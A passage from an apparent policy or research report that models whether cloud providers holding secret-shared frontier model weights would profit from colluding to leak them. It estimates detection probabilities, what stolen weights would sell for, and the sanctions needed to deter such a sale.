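Other tests need only the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same next word. Their test identified 80% to 90% of derived models, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, though the models were fairly small. A rival might also have trained its own model on the developer's published answers, which could make the two behave alike without any theft of weights.

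### Secret use

None of these tests works on a model that the developer can't access. A competitor could keep stolen weights inside its own laboratory and use them, for example, to speed up its research. Its products might then improve suspiciously fast, but having good researchers could also explain that.

States would have the strongest reasons to keep a theft secret. Banerjee argues that exposure would harm the state diplomatically and lead developers to tighten their security, making a second theft harder. An intelligence agency could also run the model on isolated computers, where no outsider could send it a secret phrase.

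A state can help a company hide this kind of betrayal from customers for decades. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it, and they rigged machines so that they could read customers' messages. Suspicions arose, particularly after Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992, and some customers canceled or suspended contracts. Journalists did not publish the full story until 2020. This is an extreme case because the intelligence agencies owned the company.

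### Whistleblowers

The main risk of exposure would then come from people who took part. In an earlier study of frauds at large US companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than either auditors or the SEC. Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

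The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of people who know. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of talking in any year. With five insiders, the chance that at least one talks within five years is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. With 30 insiders, it is 78%. Copying the shares might take only one or two engineers at each host, but more people would have to negotiate the price, approve the deal and hide the payment.

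A developer could cheaply raise a host's risk of being caught by promising a large reward to anyone at the host who proves a leak, since it would pay only if someone did. The reward would be less effective in a secret government program, where an employee who spoke out might go to prison.

### Proving which hosts did it

Even if the developer recognizes its model, it has to show who leaked it. Secret sharing makes this harder, because any K shares rebuild the same weights. If any three of five hosts can rebuild the weights, there are ten possible groups, and each host belongs to six. If the hosts were certainly to blame and every group were equally likely, each host would have a 60% chance of being guilty. If there were a 50% chance that hackers or the developer's own staff had taken the weights instead, that would drop to 30%. A civil court requires a claim to be more likely than not, and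 would also want direct evidence.

Requiring all five shares would solve part of the problem, since a leak by the hosts would then implicate all of them. But a failure at any host would stop the service. Cryptographers have also designed traceable secret sharing, which can identify a host that sells its share on its own. It works against groups smaller than the threshold, but K hosts can rebuild the weights and sell the finished file without revealing their shares.

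Watermarks can narrow the search for the source of a leak. A developer with ten hosts could split them into two groups of five and give each group a version of the model with a different hidden mark. The mark in a leaked copy would identify the group it came from, but not which members were responsible. Investigators would still need payment records, messages, network logs or a confession to identify them.

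The chance of exposure depends heavily on what the buyer does with the weights. The figures below are guesses, and the last column is the product of the two chances before it.

| Use of the weights | Chance of discovery | Chance of tracing it to the hosts | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Private use by a competitor | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Secret use by a state | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |

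Investors can also act on suspicion alone, as Uber and Notion did when they cut off Fireworks. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had hidden chips in servers made by Super Micro. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and no public evidence has confirmed it. Super Micro's stock still fell about 41% that day.

If three of five hosts had leaked the weights, the two honest ones would also fall under suspicion, so they would have a strong reason to open their logs to investigators. A host that refused to do the same would attract attention. The colluders could alter their own logs in advance, but not the records of the banks and network operators they had used.

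## What a copy of frontier model weights could sell for

The hosts can earn money from a leak only by selling the model or using it themselves, and no public sale shows what a buyer would pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 appeared online for free, and nobody has reported a sale of the unfinished models that hackers took from Fireworks AI.

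We can estimate the price from how the weights would benefit a buyer. They could spare the buyer the cost of training a model, bring in a profit, save a lagging developer time, or help a state's intelligence agencies and military. These benefits overlap, so adding them up would overstate the price. The estimates range from about $100 million to about $20 billion, and the lower end looks more realistic for a model that is already on sale.

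### The cost of training a replacement

A buyer that could train an equally good model itself would not normally pay more for a stolen one than the training would cost. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts training-cost estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026. The most expensive single training run is estimated to have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

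Before that final run, developers also pay for experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If a final run costs $500 million, these shares imply total research computing spending of $2.2 billion to $5.2 billion.

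Few buyers would need to spend that much, because much of the money goes on finding out which ideas work. Denain and Wu point out that competitors can learn these from publications, rumors and the behavior of released models. Waiting would reduce the cost further. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training runs stop growing, and values stolen weights at the training cost they save. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, as methods and chips improve. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million to reproduce today would cost $125 million in a year.

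A company that can't get enough chips to train an equivalent model might pay more for a copy than the training would cost. But the same shortage would limit how much it could use the copy.

### What a buyer could earn

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but most of it went on costs that a thief would have to pay too, so a copy of its best model is probably worth less than the tens of billions that revenue alone would suggest. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it made an operating loss. On an adjusted basis, it made an operating profit of almost $2 billion, or 11% of revenue, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

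The buyer would also lack Anthropic's customers, sales staff and brand. Large companies would be wary of a supplier that hadn't explained where its frontier model came from, and Anthropic would still be competing for their business.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates what one generation of models earned. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025. In those four months, OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products and spent about $4 billion on the computing to run them, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch, which a thief would not have to pay.

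So a thief that had somehow taken over OpenAI's entire business for four months could have made a gross profit of roughly $2 billion. Most buyers would make far less. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A buyer that won a tenth of OpenAI's business in those four months would have made about $200 million.

Even that is too much, because the buyer could have earned something with a model that anyone can download for free. If the buyer would make a profit of $120 million with a free model and $200 million with the stolen one, the stolen weights are worth $80 million to it.

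A hyperscaler that kept the copy for itself would already have the computers and the customers. Selling access to the model openly would be risky, but its own staff could use it. Suppose it pays the developer $2 billion a year for its employees' use. Anthropic projected a gross margin of around 40% in late 2025, as Sevilla and colleagues note. At that margin, running a stolen copy would save the hyperscaler about $800 million a year, since it would still have to supply the computing. But it would look suspicious if the hyperscaler suddenly stopped buying a product it evidently still needed.

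### How much time the weights would save

Stolen weights would immediately give a developer behind the frontier capabilities it would otherwise reach later. The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough estimate of the time saved. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined measure of ability. The gap in hacking ability is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

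*How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, since developers can tune a model to a test they have seen.

The value of those months depends on the buyer's research budget. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, so ten months of it cost about $118 million. Z.ai spent $216 million, so ten months cost $180 million. A company that spent $5 billion a year and lagged by four months would save about $1.7 billion.

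These figures are upper limits, because the weights contain the finished model but little of the knowledge used to build it. In its later work on protecting research secrets, RAND describes that knowledge as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A buyer without it would catch up for one generation and then fall behind again. But Banerjee says that if the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief might extract some of the developer's methods by questioning the model.

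### The case that even states would pay little

Banerjee suggests that other countries might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model but doubts that it has much financial value. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a stolen model would be little better than one the buyer could download. A state such as Russia also couldn't match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Banerjee thinks that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would want to buy, so the hosts would have few competing bidders.

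China is the most likely buyer, and it is short of computing capacity too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That shortage is a major obstacle to serving millions of customers, but less of one for an intelligence agency, which might need only a few thousand chips to search for software flaws.

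The published prices of other spying tools are also far below a billion dollars. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for a set of flaws that would let a buyer take over an iPhone. A frontier model has many more uses than one set of flaws, so a state should be willing to pay more for it. But judging by these prices, $100 million would be a very large purchase in this trade.

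The hosts would also struggle to get a good price for something they can't sell openly. A buyer can test the model by sending it questions, but it can't be sure that the hosts won't sell the same file to a rival country next month, and no court would enforce a promise of exclusivity. If the hosts sold to five states at $100 million each, they would earn $500 million, but each sale would raise the risk of exposure.

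### The case for billions

The weights of a model that the public can't use yet could arguably sell for a high price, because no free substitute or imitation exists and the developer's customers have not shown the world what the model can do.

Banerjee thinks such a model would be worth stealing mainly if it sped up AI research, for example by a factor of five. Developers value such speedups. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

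One way to price the advantage is to ask how much extra research the buyer would get. If a model makes research s times as fast,

value = (s − 1) × yearly research budget × years of use.

A fivefold speed-up would give MiniMax an extra 4 × $141 million, or $564 million, of research in a year. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025. For a developer spending that much a year, a model that made research only 50% faster for six months would be worth $3.75 billion.

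This probably overstates the value for most buyers. An AI doing research needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments, so a company short of chips would get a smaller speed-up from the same weights. The companies with the largest budgets are mostly American rivals that already have strong unreleased models. But a government that saw AI as a contest it must not lose might value a lead at far more than the cost of the research.

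The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that China has strong incentives to steal unreleased models, among other reasons because it could get around American export controls by using a large stolen model to train smaller ones that need fewer chips. This partly answers the objection that buyers lack computing capacity.

A copy could also be worth billions for intelligence use. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that recent discoveries by AI companies threatened widely used encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic said their unreleased models had found the weaknesses, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The companies will not publish their methods and plan to switch their own systems to other encryption by mid-2027.

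A state that obtained one of these models might find the same weaknesses and read messages it had collected over the years. The United States alone spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence, so a large state could afford several billion for that. The state could read fewer new messages as companies changed their encryption, but those it had collected earlier would stay readable. It might also find the weaknesses without the model, now that it knows there is something to find.

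A developer with enough machines of its own could keep its unreleased models on them, so cloud providers would not have the most valuable weights.

### Imitating the model from its answers

Buyers won't pay the hosts much more than it would cost to get a similar model some other way. For a released model, the cheapest way is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a September warning from three US agencies that six firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

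Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's count that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. At a dollar per exchange, which is probably far too high, the collection would have cost about $13 million. An imitator must also train its own model on the answers, but that would cost less than doing all the original research.

Distillation trains an imitation on answers collected from the original model, so the imitation may do worse on tasks those answers don't cover. The developer can also block accounts that ask suspiciously many questions. Stolen weights would be worth the difference between the real model and the imitation, which may be a few months of progress. Distillation isn't an alternative to stealing the weights if nobody outside the developer can question the model.

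### Stealing the weights directly

A state could also break into the developer's systems instead of paying the hosts. Secret sharing protects the weights on the hosts' machines, but the complete file has to exist somewhere while the developer trains the model and splits the weights into shares.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop. The table gives the people, time and money RAND assumed each attacker would have.

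| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
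| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion |

The *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes the story, which relied on two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had written in August that sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown flaws were "out of scope" for its safeguards, and that no frontier developer met that standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading developers at about level 3.

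If that is right, a capable state could attempt a theft for about $10 million. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, a successful theft would cost $100 million on average. A state with that option has little reason to pay the hosts $5 billion.

A state that could steal the weights itself might still pay a cloud provider hosting them more than $100 million. A failed break-in could warn the developer, and a year-long operation might yield a model that was already out of date. The provider can deliver the current model within days. But it would know who had bought the model, a risk the state would avoid by stealing the weights itself.

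Small groups have already broken into leading developers' systems. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in 2026. Copying a company's weights is harder than getting into its systems, because the weights are very large files that the developer can guard separately.

Developers are trying to make theft harder. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that some measures, such as securing hardware supply chains and buildings, will take years.

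If better security at the developer meant that a state needed a billion-dollar operation to steal the weights directly, the state would be willing to offer more to the hosts in a secret-sharing scheme. A developer that reached security level 5 would therefore need larger penalties for its hosts than it needs now.

### How quickly the weights lose value

Suppose a copy earns $1 billion in its first month and loses half its earning power every six months as better models appear. Each month then brings in 2^(−1/6), or about 89%, of what the month before did, and the total over an unlimited period is

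$1 billion ÷ (1 − 0.891) = about $9.2 billion.

The copy would earn $12 billion in every year of use if it did not lose value with age. Because it does, half of the $9.2 billion total comes in the first six months, and a buyer that needed six months to agree on a price and set up its machines would lose that half. Discounting future earnings at 8% a year would lower the total by only about 5%.

The total changes a great deal with the speed of ageing.

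| Earning power halves every | Total earnings |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $4.8 billion |
| 6 months | $9.2 billion |
| 12 months | $17.8 billion |

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites a fourfold yearly fall in training costs, which means they halve every six months. This is the most direct evidence available on the price of weights, because it measures how quickly a replacement gets cheaper. Epoch AI has also estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, halving about every three months. That cost is what users pay to have a task done, and it falls partly because chips improve and developers build smaller models. Better chips would also make a stolen model cheaper to run, so Epoch's estimate doesn't show how fast weights lose value.

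Competition may reduce the value faster than either figure suggests. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that depreciates rapidly, and note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, views each model as a business that earns back about twice its training cost, but Dubach objects in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that those earnings might never arrive if an open model of similar quality appeared six months later.

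A stolen model loses its advantage once a free model matches it. Suppose the $1 billion in the first month is what the copy earns beyond a free model, and this extra revenue falls by the same amount each month until it reaches zero. If that takes four months, the copy earns $1 billion, $750 million, $500 million and $250 million, or $2.5 billion in all. If it takes ten months, the total is $5.5 billion, still well below $9.2 billion.

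Old models can stay useful after better ones appear, though. OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o, released in May 2024, while GPT-5 was its leading model. A state that had adapted a stolen model to a particular task might also keep using it.

### A low, a middle and a high price

A low price of $100 million fits a model that is already on sale and a buyer with limited computing capacity. It matches Banerjee's figure for what a state might pay and the rough cost of stealing the weights directly, and is close to what MiniMax would save in ten months. The buyer has no reason to pay much more, because it can imitate the model, wait for a free equivalent or try to steal the weights.

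The middle price is $2 billion. Getting it would require a buyer with large data centers and either many customers or a big research program. OpenAI's gross profit during GPT-5's four months was about $2 billion, and a company that spent $5 billion a year on research would save slightly less than that by gaining four months. The lower estimate for a replacement's full research cost, $2.2 billion, is also close. These figures describe companies about as large as OpenAI was in 2024 or 2025. Few such companies would be both behind the frontier and willing to buy stolen weights, and a smaller buyer might pay this much only for a strong unreleased model.

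A price as high as $20 billion would require an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research and a buyer that can use it on an enormous scale. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If a state spent $40 billion a year on research and the stolen model made that research 50% faster for one year, the extra research would be worth $20 billion.

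That is 20 times the budget RAND assumed for the most ambitious theft. The state would pay it only if it expected direct theft to fail or take too long, and trusted the hosts not to sell the model to anyone else. No known buyer meets all of these conditions today. The price still matters because developers' budgets are growing quickly, and a developer that splits its weights now will probably use the same hosts for later models.

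## Comparing the losses with the value of a leak

Suppose three equal hyperscalers sell a model's weights, and exposure would cost each company 1.3% of its value, the average loss after a data breach. With a 15% chance of exposure, they profit only if the weights sell for more than about $10.5 billion. This is about five times the middle price of $2 billion and about half the high price of $20 billion. Three small hosts could profit from a sale at well under $1 billion.

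### The break-even formulas

For K equal hosts with a detection probability p and a sanction F each, collusion breaks even when a host's share of the prize equals its expected loss, p × F. This gives

break-even prize if they keep the money = K × p × F.

If exposed hosts have to give up the money, each receives its share only with probability 1 − p, so

break-even prize if they forfeit the money = K × p × F ÷ (1 − p).

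Lin and colleagues use the first condition, and Shamis and colleagues use the second. With three hosts and a 15% chance of exposure, the break-even prize is 0.45 × F if exposed hosts keep the money and about 0.53 × F if they forfeit it.

The table applies both formulas to different estimates of F. The last column lists the prices at which a leak would not pay, out of $100 million (low), $2 billion (middle) and $20 billion (high).

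| What each host loses if exposed | F | Break-even prize, money kept | Break-even prize, money forfeited | Prices deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% of a $1.8 trillion company | $135 billion | $61 billion | $71 billion | All three |
| 1.3% of a $1.8 trillion company | $23.4 billion | $10.5 billion | $12.4 billion | Low and middle |
| Amazon's contract with Anthropic | $18.5 billion | $8.3 billion | $9.8 billion | Low and middle |
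| Privacy fines alone | $5.8 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.1 billion | Low and middle |
| Average dollar loss from a data breach | $1.9 billion | $0.86 billion | $1.0 billion | Low |
| Median dollar loss from a data breach | $105 million | $47 million | $56 million | None |

The 7.5% loss is the weakly supported figure behind the trillion-dollar estimate by Shamis and colleagues. The 1.3%, the $1.9 billion and the $105 million come from Maréchal and colleagues. The two dollar figures are low because most companies in that study were far smaller than a hyperscaler, so the 1.3% row is the better guide for one. That percentage may still be too high, since some studies found that large companies lose a smaller percentage.

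The estimated fine is based on Amazon paying the same share of its revenue as Coupang did in South Korea. This estimate is probably too high, because model weights are usually not personal data.

The contract row uses new figures from Anthropic's amended prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon over ten years, $121.3 billion with Google over about seven and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over a little less than seven. If each host keeps 25% of this revenue as profit and discounts future profit by about 8% a year, losing the contract would cost Amazon $18.5 billion, Google about $22 billion and Microsoft about $8 billion. If the three colluded and risked only their Anthropic contracts, the break-even prize would be 15% of their combined loss, or about $7.4 billion.

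### Why the rows can't be added together

The $23.4 billion fall in market value already includes the contracts investors expect the host to lose and the fines they expect it to pay, so adding the $18.5 billion contract would count it twice.

The contract figures can instead be used to check the 1.3%. Sean notes that Anthropic's $110 billion is about 19% of the roughly $578 billion in signed business that Amazon's cloud had yet to deliver at the end of September 2026. If Amazon lost the Anthropic contract and a tenth of the rest, the lost profit would be about $30 billion at a 25% margin, or about $45 billion at the 37% margin that Amazon's cloud earned in 2024. That is 1% to 1.5% of the value of a $3 trillion company. The tenth is a guess, but the result shows that 1.3% is a plausible loss for a company of this size.

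Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Enters $3 Trillion Club as AI, Cloud Growth Power Rally* (2026) reports that Amazon's market value reached $3 trillion in August 2026. At that value, a 1.3% loss is $39 billion, and the break-even prize for three equal hosts is $17.6 billion if they keep the money or $20.6 billion if they forfeit it. The high price of $20 billion falls between the two. Amazon's stock had risen 15% in one day after strong results shortly before it reached $3 trillion, so a 1.3% fall might not worry its board much.

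### Which input matters most

The next table starts from three hosts, a 15% chance of exposure, a sanction of $23.4 billion, a price of $2 billion and colluders who keep the money. With these inputs, the break-even prize is 5.3 times the price. Each row changes only one input. A ratio below 1 means the leak pays.

| Input | Range | Break-even prize ÷ price |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the weights | $100 million to $20 billion | 105 to 0.5 |
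| Sanction (F) | $1.9 billion to $135 billion | 0.4 to 30 |
| Detection probability (p) | 4.5% to 36% | 1.6 to 13 |
| Number of colluders needed (K) | 2 to 5 | 3.5 to 8.8 |
| Colluders forfeit the money | No or yes | 5.3 or 6.2 |

The price changes the answer most, by a factor of 200, followed by the sanction, by a factor of about 70. Only these two can make the leak profitable on their own. For hyperscalers, the sanction matters less than it appears to in the table, because even the smallest average loss in the stock-price studies, 0.3%, would be $5.4 billion for a $1.8 trillion company, which is just enough to deter a $2 billion sale.

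Changing one input at a time ignores a connection between price and detection. A state buying an unreleased model might pay the most and also be the hardest buyer to catch. If secret use by a state has only a 4.5% chance of being exposed, the break-even prize drops from $10.5 billion to $3.2 billion. Deterring a $20 billion sale at that probability would take a sanction of about $148 billion per host, or 8.2% of the value of a $1.8 trillion company.

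A developer that wants to be sure deterrence holds should use pessimistic figures for every input. Lin and colleagues point out that if deterrence holds with an upper bound on the value of a leak and a lower bound on the penalty, the developer doesn't need exact estimates. With a 0.3% loss and a 4.5% chance of exposure, three hyperscalers would break even at about $730 million, which is above the low price but below the middle one. Even 0.3% isn't a true lower bound, because Maréchal and colleagues could not distinguish the average loss across all cyber incidents from zero after their corrections.

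The middle price may also become too low as research budgets grow. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. A competitor with the same budget that gained four months from stolen weights would save up to $6.5 billion. If budgets doubled, the saving would be up to $13 billion, more than the $10.5 billion break-even prize. The sanction would keep pace with the prize only if the hosts' market values grew too.

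Requiring more hosts helps more than the table shows if each additional colluder makes exposure more likely. If each colluder has an independent 5.3% chance of exposing the plot, as in the model by Shamis and colleagues, the probability of detection is about 10% with two colluders and 24% with five. The break-even prize then rises from $4.8 billion with two colluders to about $28 billion with five.

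This works only if the additional hosts have as much to lose as the others. Under Zipf's law, with five hosts and a threshold of three, the three smallest sanctions add up to 78% of the largest, while with seven hosts and a threshold of four, the four smallest add up to 76%. A developer that added two smaller hosts would therefore benefit only from the higher chance that one of the four colluders would reveal the plot.

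### Two hosts

Many secret-sharing designs use only two hosts, and both must collude to rebuild the weights. With the same sanction and detection probability, the break-even prize is 2 × 0.15 × $23.4 billion, or $7.0 billion, a third less than with three colluders.

However, two hosts may be easier to catch, because a leak by the hosts would implicate both of them. If this raised the detection probability from 15% to 22.5%, two hosts would be as hard to tempt as three.

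The developer also has more control over who could collude. It can choose two hyperscalers and know that any leak from the hosts must involve both.

### When some hosts are small

The table below shows how the break-even prize changes when a developer with five hosts replaces hyperscalers with smaller companies. It assumes that any three hosts can rebuild the weights, that the chance of exposure is 15%, and that each hyperscaler would lose $23.4 billion if exposed. The hosts keep the prize even if they are exposed and can divide it as they like, so the break-even prize is 15% of the sum of the three smallest sanctions.

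| Hosts | Break-even prize if each small host would lose $1 billion | Break-even prize if each small host would lose $9.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | $10.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Four hyperscalers, one small host | $7.2 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Three hyperscalers, two small hosts | $3.8 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Two hyperscalers, three small hosts | $0.45 billion | $4.1 billion |

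If the colluders had to split the money equally, the first two replacements would not matter, because the group would still need a hyperscaler, which would demand as large a share as before. The third replacement would still matter just as much, because the small hosts could then collude without the hyperscalers.

If the three small hosts were worth only $1 billion each, the $0.45 billion in the last row would not rise even if exposure were certain to ruin them, because shareholders cannot lose more than their company is worth.

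Kahn reports that Anthropic already buys computing from smaller companies, including Nscale and Lambda, as well as from hyperscalers. The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) puts the British data center operator's planned stock-market listing at $35 billion. If that is the value of the whole company, a 26% fall like SolarWinds's would cost it $9.1 billion, the figure in the table's last column.

A smaller company can have more to lose than a larger one. If exposure destroyed Nscale, its shareholders would lose $35 billion, more than shareholders of a $1.8 trillion hyperscaler would lose if its stock fell 1.3%. A specialized host that depends on a few AI developers might well collapse after selling one developer's weights. A developer choosing between hosts should therefore compare their potential losses in dollars, which depend on how specialized each host is as well as on its size.

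Weak finances may be a bigger problem than small size. Nscale lost $1.02 billion in six months and had not secured financing for the $44.6 billion of computing it plans to build for Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). It had $5.5 billion of debt and told investors it would need more capital (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*).

Suppose a host will go bankrupt unless it raises $1 billion within a few months. If it stays honest and finds no lender, its shareholders lose everything, so the threat of exposure no longer deters them. A $1 billion share of the leak's value could save the company. Nothing suggests that Nscale is this desperate, and leaking would put at risk its contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic, which are worth $103.4 billion.

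A host's value can also fall quickly. Thoelcke wrote in early November, in *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* (2026), that the two companies, which specialize in renting out AI computing, had lost roughly half their value in a month. The most their shareholders could lose from a leak fell by the same proportion, but a copy of the weights they might host was presumably worth as much as before. A developer that judged in September that its hosts had enough to lose to be deterred might have reached the opposite conclusion in November.

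CoreWeave also had $41.6 billion of corporate debt (Sirois, 2026, *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains*). Some of its bonds were yielding more than 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*), so investors evidently saw a serious risk of default. If a leak ruined an indebted host, its lenders would bear much of the loss despite having no say in the decision to leak.

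CoreWeave's plans for raising money give it a reason not to leak weights, though. Its chief executive expected most of the capital it needs in 2027 to come from hardware partners such as Nvidia and from customers paying in advance. Few customers would pay in advance to a host that had sold another customer's secrets, so getting caught could cut off the money CoreWeave needs to keep building.

### What would make the sanction larger

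A deliberate betrayal would probably cost a host more than an ordinary breach. If each host lost $47 billion, in line with the British cases of financial misconduct against customers or investors, the break-even prize for three hosts would be about $21 billion, just above the high price.

Trade-secret damages can have a similar effect because they grow with the value of the weights. Suppose exposed colluders keep the money but together pay m times the prize in damages and criminal fines, in addition to losing F each. Each host now expects to lose p × (F + m × prize ÷ K), and the break-even prize becomes

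K × p × F ÷ (1 − p × m).

If m is 1, this formula is the same as the one for hosts that forfeit the money, since paying damages equal to the prize has the same effect as giving it back. With a 15% chance of exposure and a sanction of $23.4 billion, triple damages raise the break-even prize from $10.5 billion to $19 billion. If the developer's loss equals the price, the legal maximum, including criminal fines, is about six times the prize, which would raise the break-even prize to $105 billion.

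Courts rarely impose the maximum damages, and damages have much effect only if a leak is reasonably likely to be detected. If the chance of detection is 4.5%, even the legal maximum raises the break-even prize only from $3.2 billion to $4.3 billion. Adding these damages to a sanction based on ordinary breaches involves very little double counting, because fines and settlements made up only a small part of the losses from those breaches.

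A host that owns part of the developer would lose money even if nobody traced the leak. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each can waive its limit. If a leak reduced Anthropic's value by $50 billion, the owner of a 12% stake would lose $6 billion. Three hosts with such stakes would each expect to lose $9.5 billion, made up of $3.5 billion from possible exposure and $6 billion from their stakes, so the break-even prize would be $28.5 billion.

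That figure is right if F comes from ordinary breaches, where the breached companies usually owned no stake in their customers. If F is an estimate of the host's total loss of value after exposure, it already includes the loss on the stake. The $6 billion should then be added only in the 85% of cases in which nobody exposes the host, and the break-even prize is about $26 billion. Amazon's $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic add less to its potential loss than shares would, because at maturity it can recover them by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

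### What would make it smaller

Anthropic could not easily leave a host that it only suspected of selling its weights. Zinner explains that Anthropic can end its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Selling the weights would surely be a serious breach that no host could undo, but Anthropic would have to prove the sale. Until then, it would generally owe the minimum payments even if it moved its work elsewhere.

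SpaceX has less protection because, after the first months of 2027, either side can cancel its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Those agreements should bring in about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and it could lose that revenue even if Anthropic only suspected a leak.

A host that lost its contract might find another customer. If Amazon had already built everything for its Anthropic contract and could rent it out again at the same price after six months, it would lose about $4.7 billion instead of $18.5 billion. For three hosts in that position, the break-even prize would be about $2.1 billion, almost exactly the middle price.

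Government protection could reduce both the sanction and the chance of exposure. If it halved each, the break-even prize would fall from $10.5 billion to $2.6 billion. A government that kept the leak secret and granted the hosts immunity could reduce the break-even prize almost to zero.

Insurance would probably reduce the sanction only if the host convinced its insurer that a rogue employee had acted alone.

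### What the calculation leaves out

Some buyers would offer favors instead of money. A state could offer a cloud provider government contracts, tax breaks or permission to build data centers, and a rival AI developer could offer to buy more computing from it. The break-even formulas can include these favors only if someone puts a dollar value on them. The favors would also be easier to hide than a payment of several billion dollars, because companies routinely receive contracts and permits.

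A government could also use threats. Suppose a host expects to lose $3.5 billion from handing over its share, and a government threatens to withdraw $10 billion of future business if the host refuses. The host is better off complying even if it receives nothing, so the break-even prize is irrelevant. The developer would then need hosts that no single government could threaten.

The formulas also cover only one group of colluders at a time. With five hosts, there are ten possible groups of three. Each might fear that another will sell first, since a second copy would probably sell for less, and this could push hosts to leak sooner. Lin and colleagues leave this competition between groups as an open problem.

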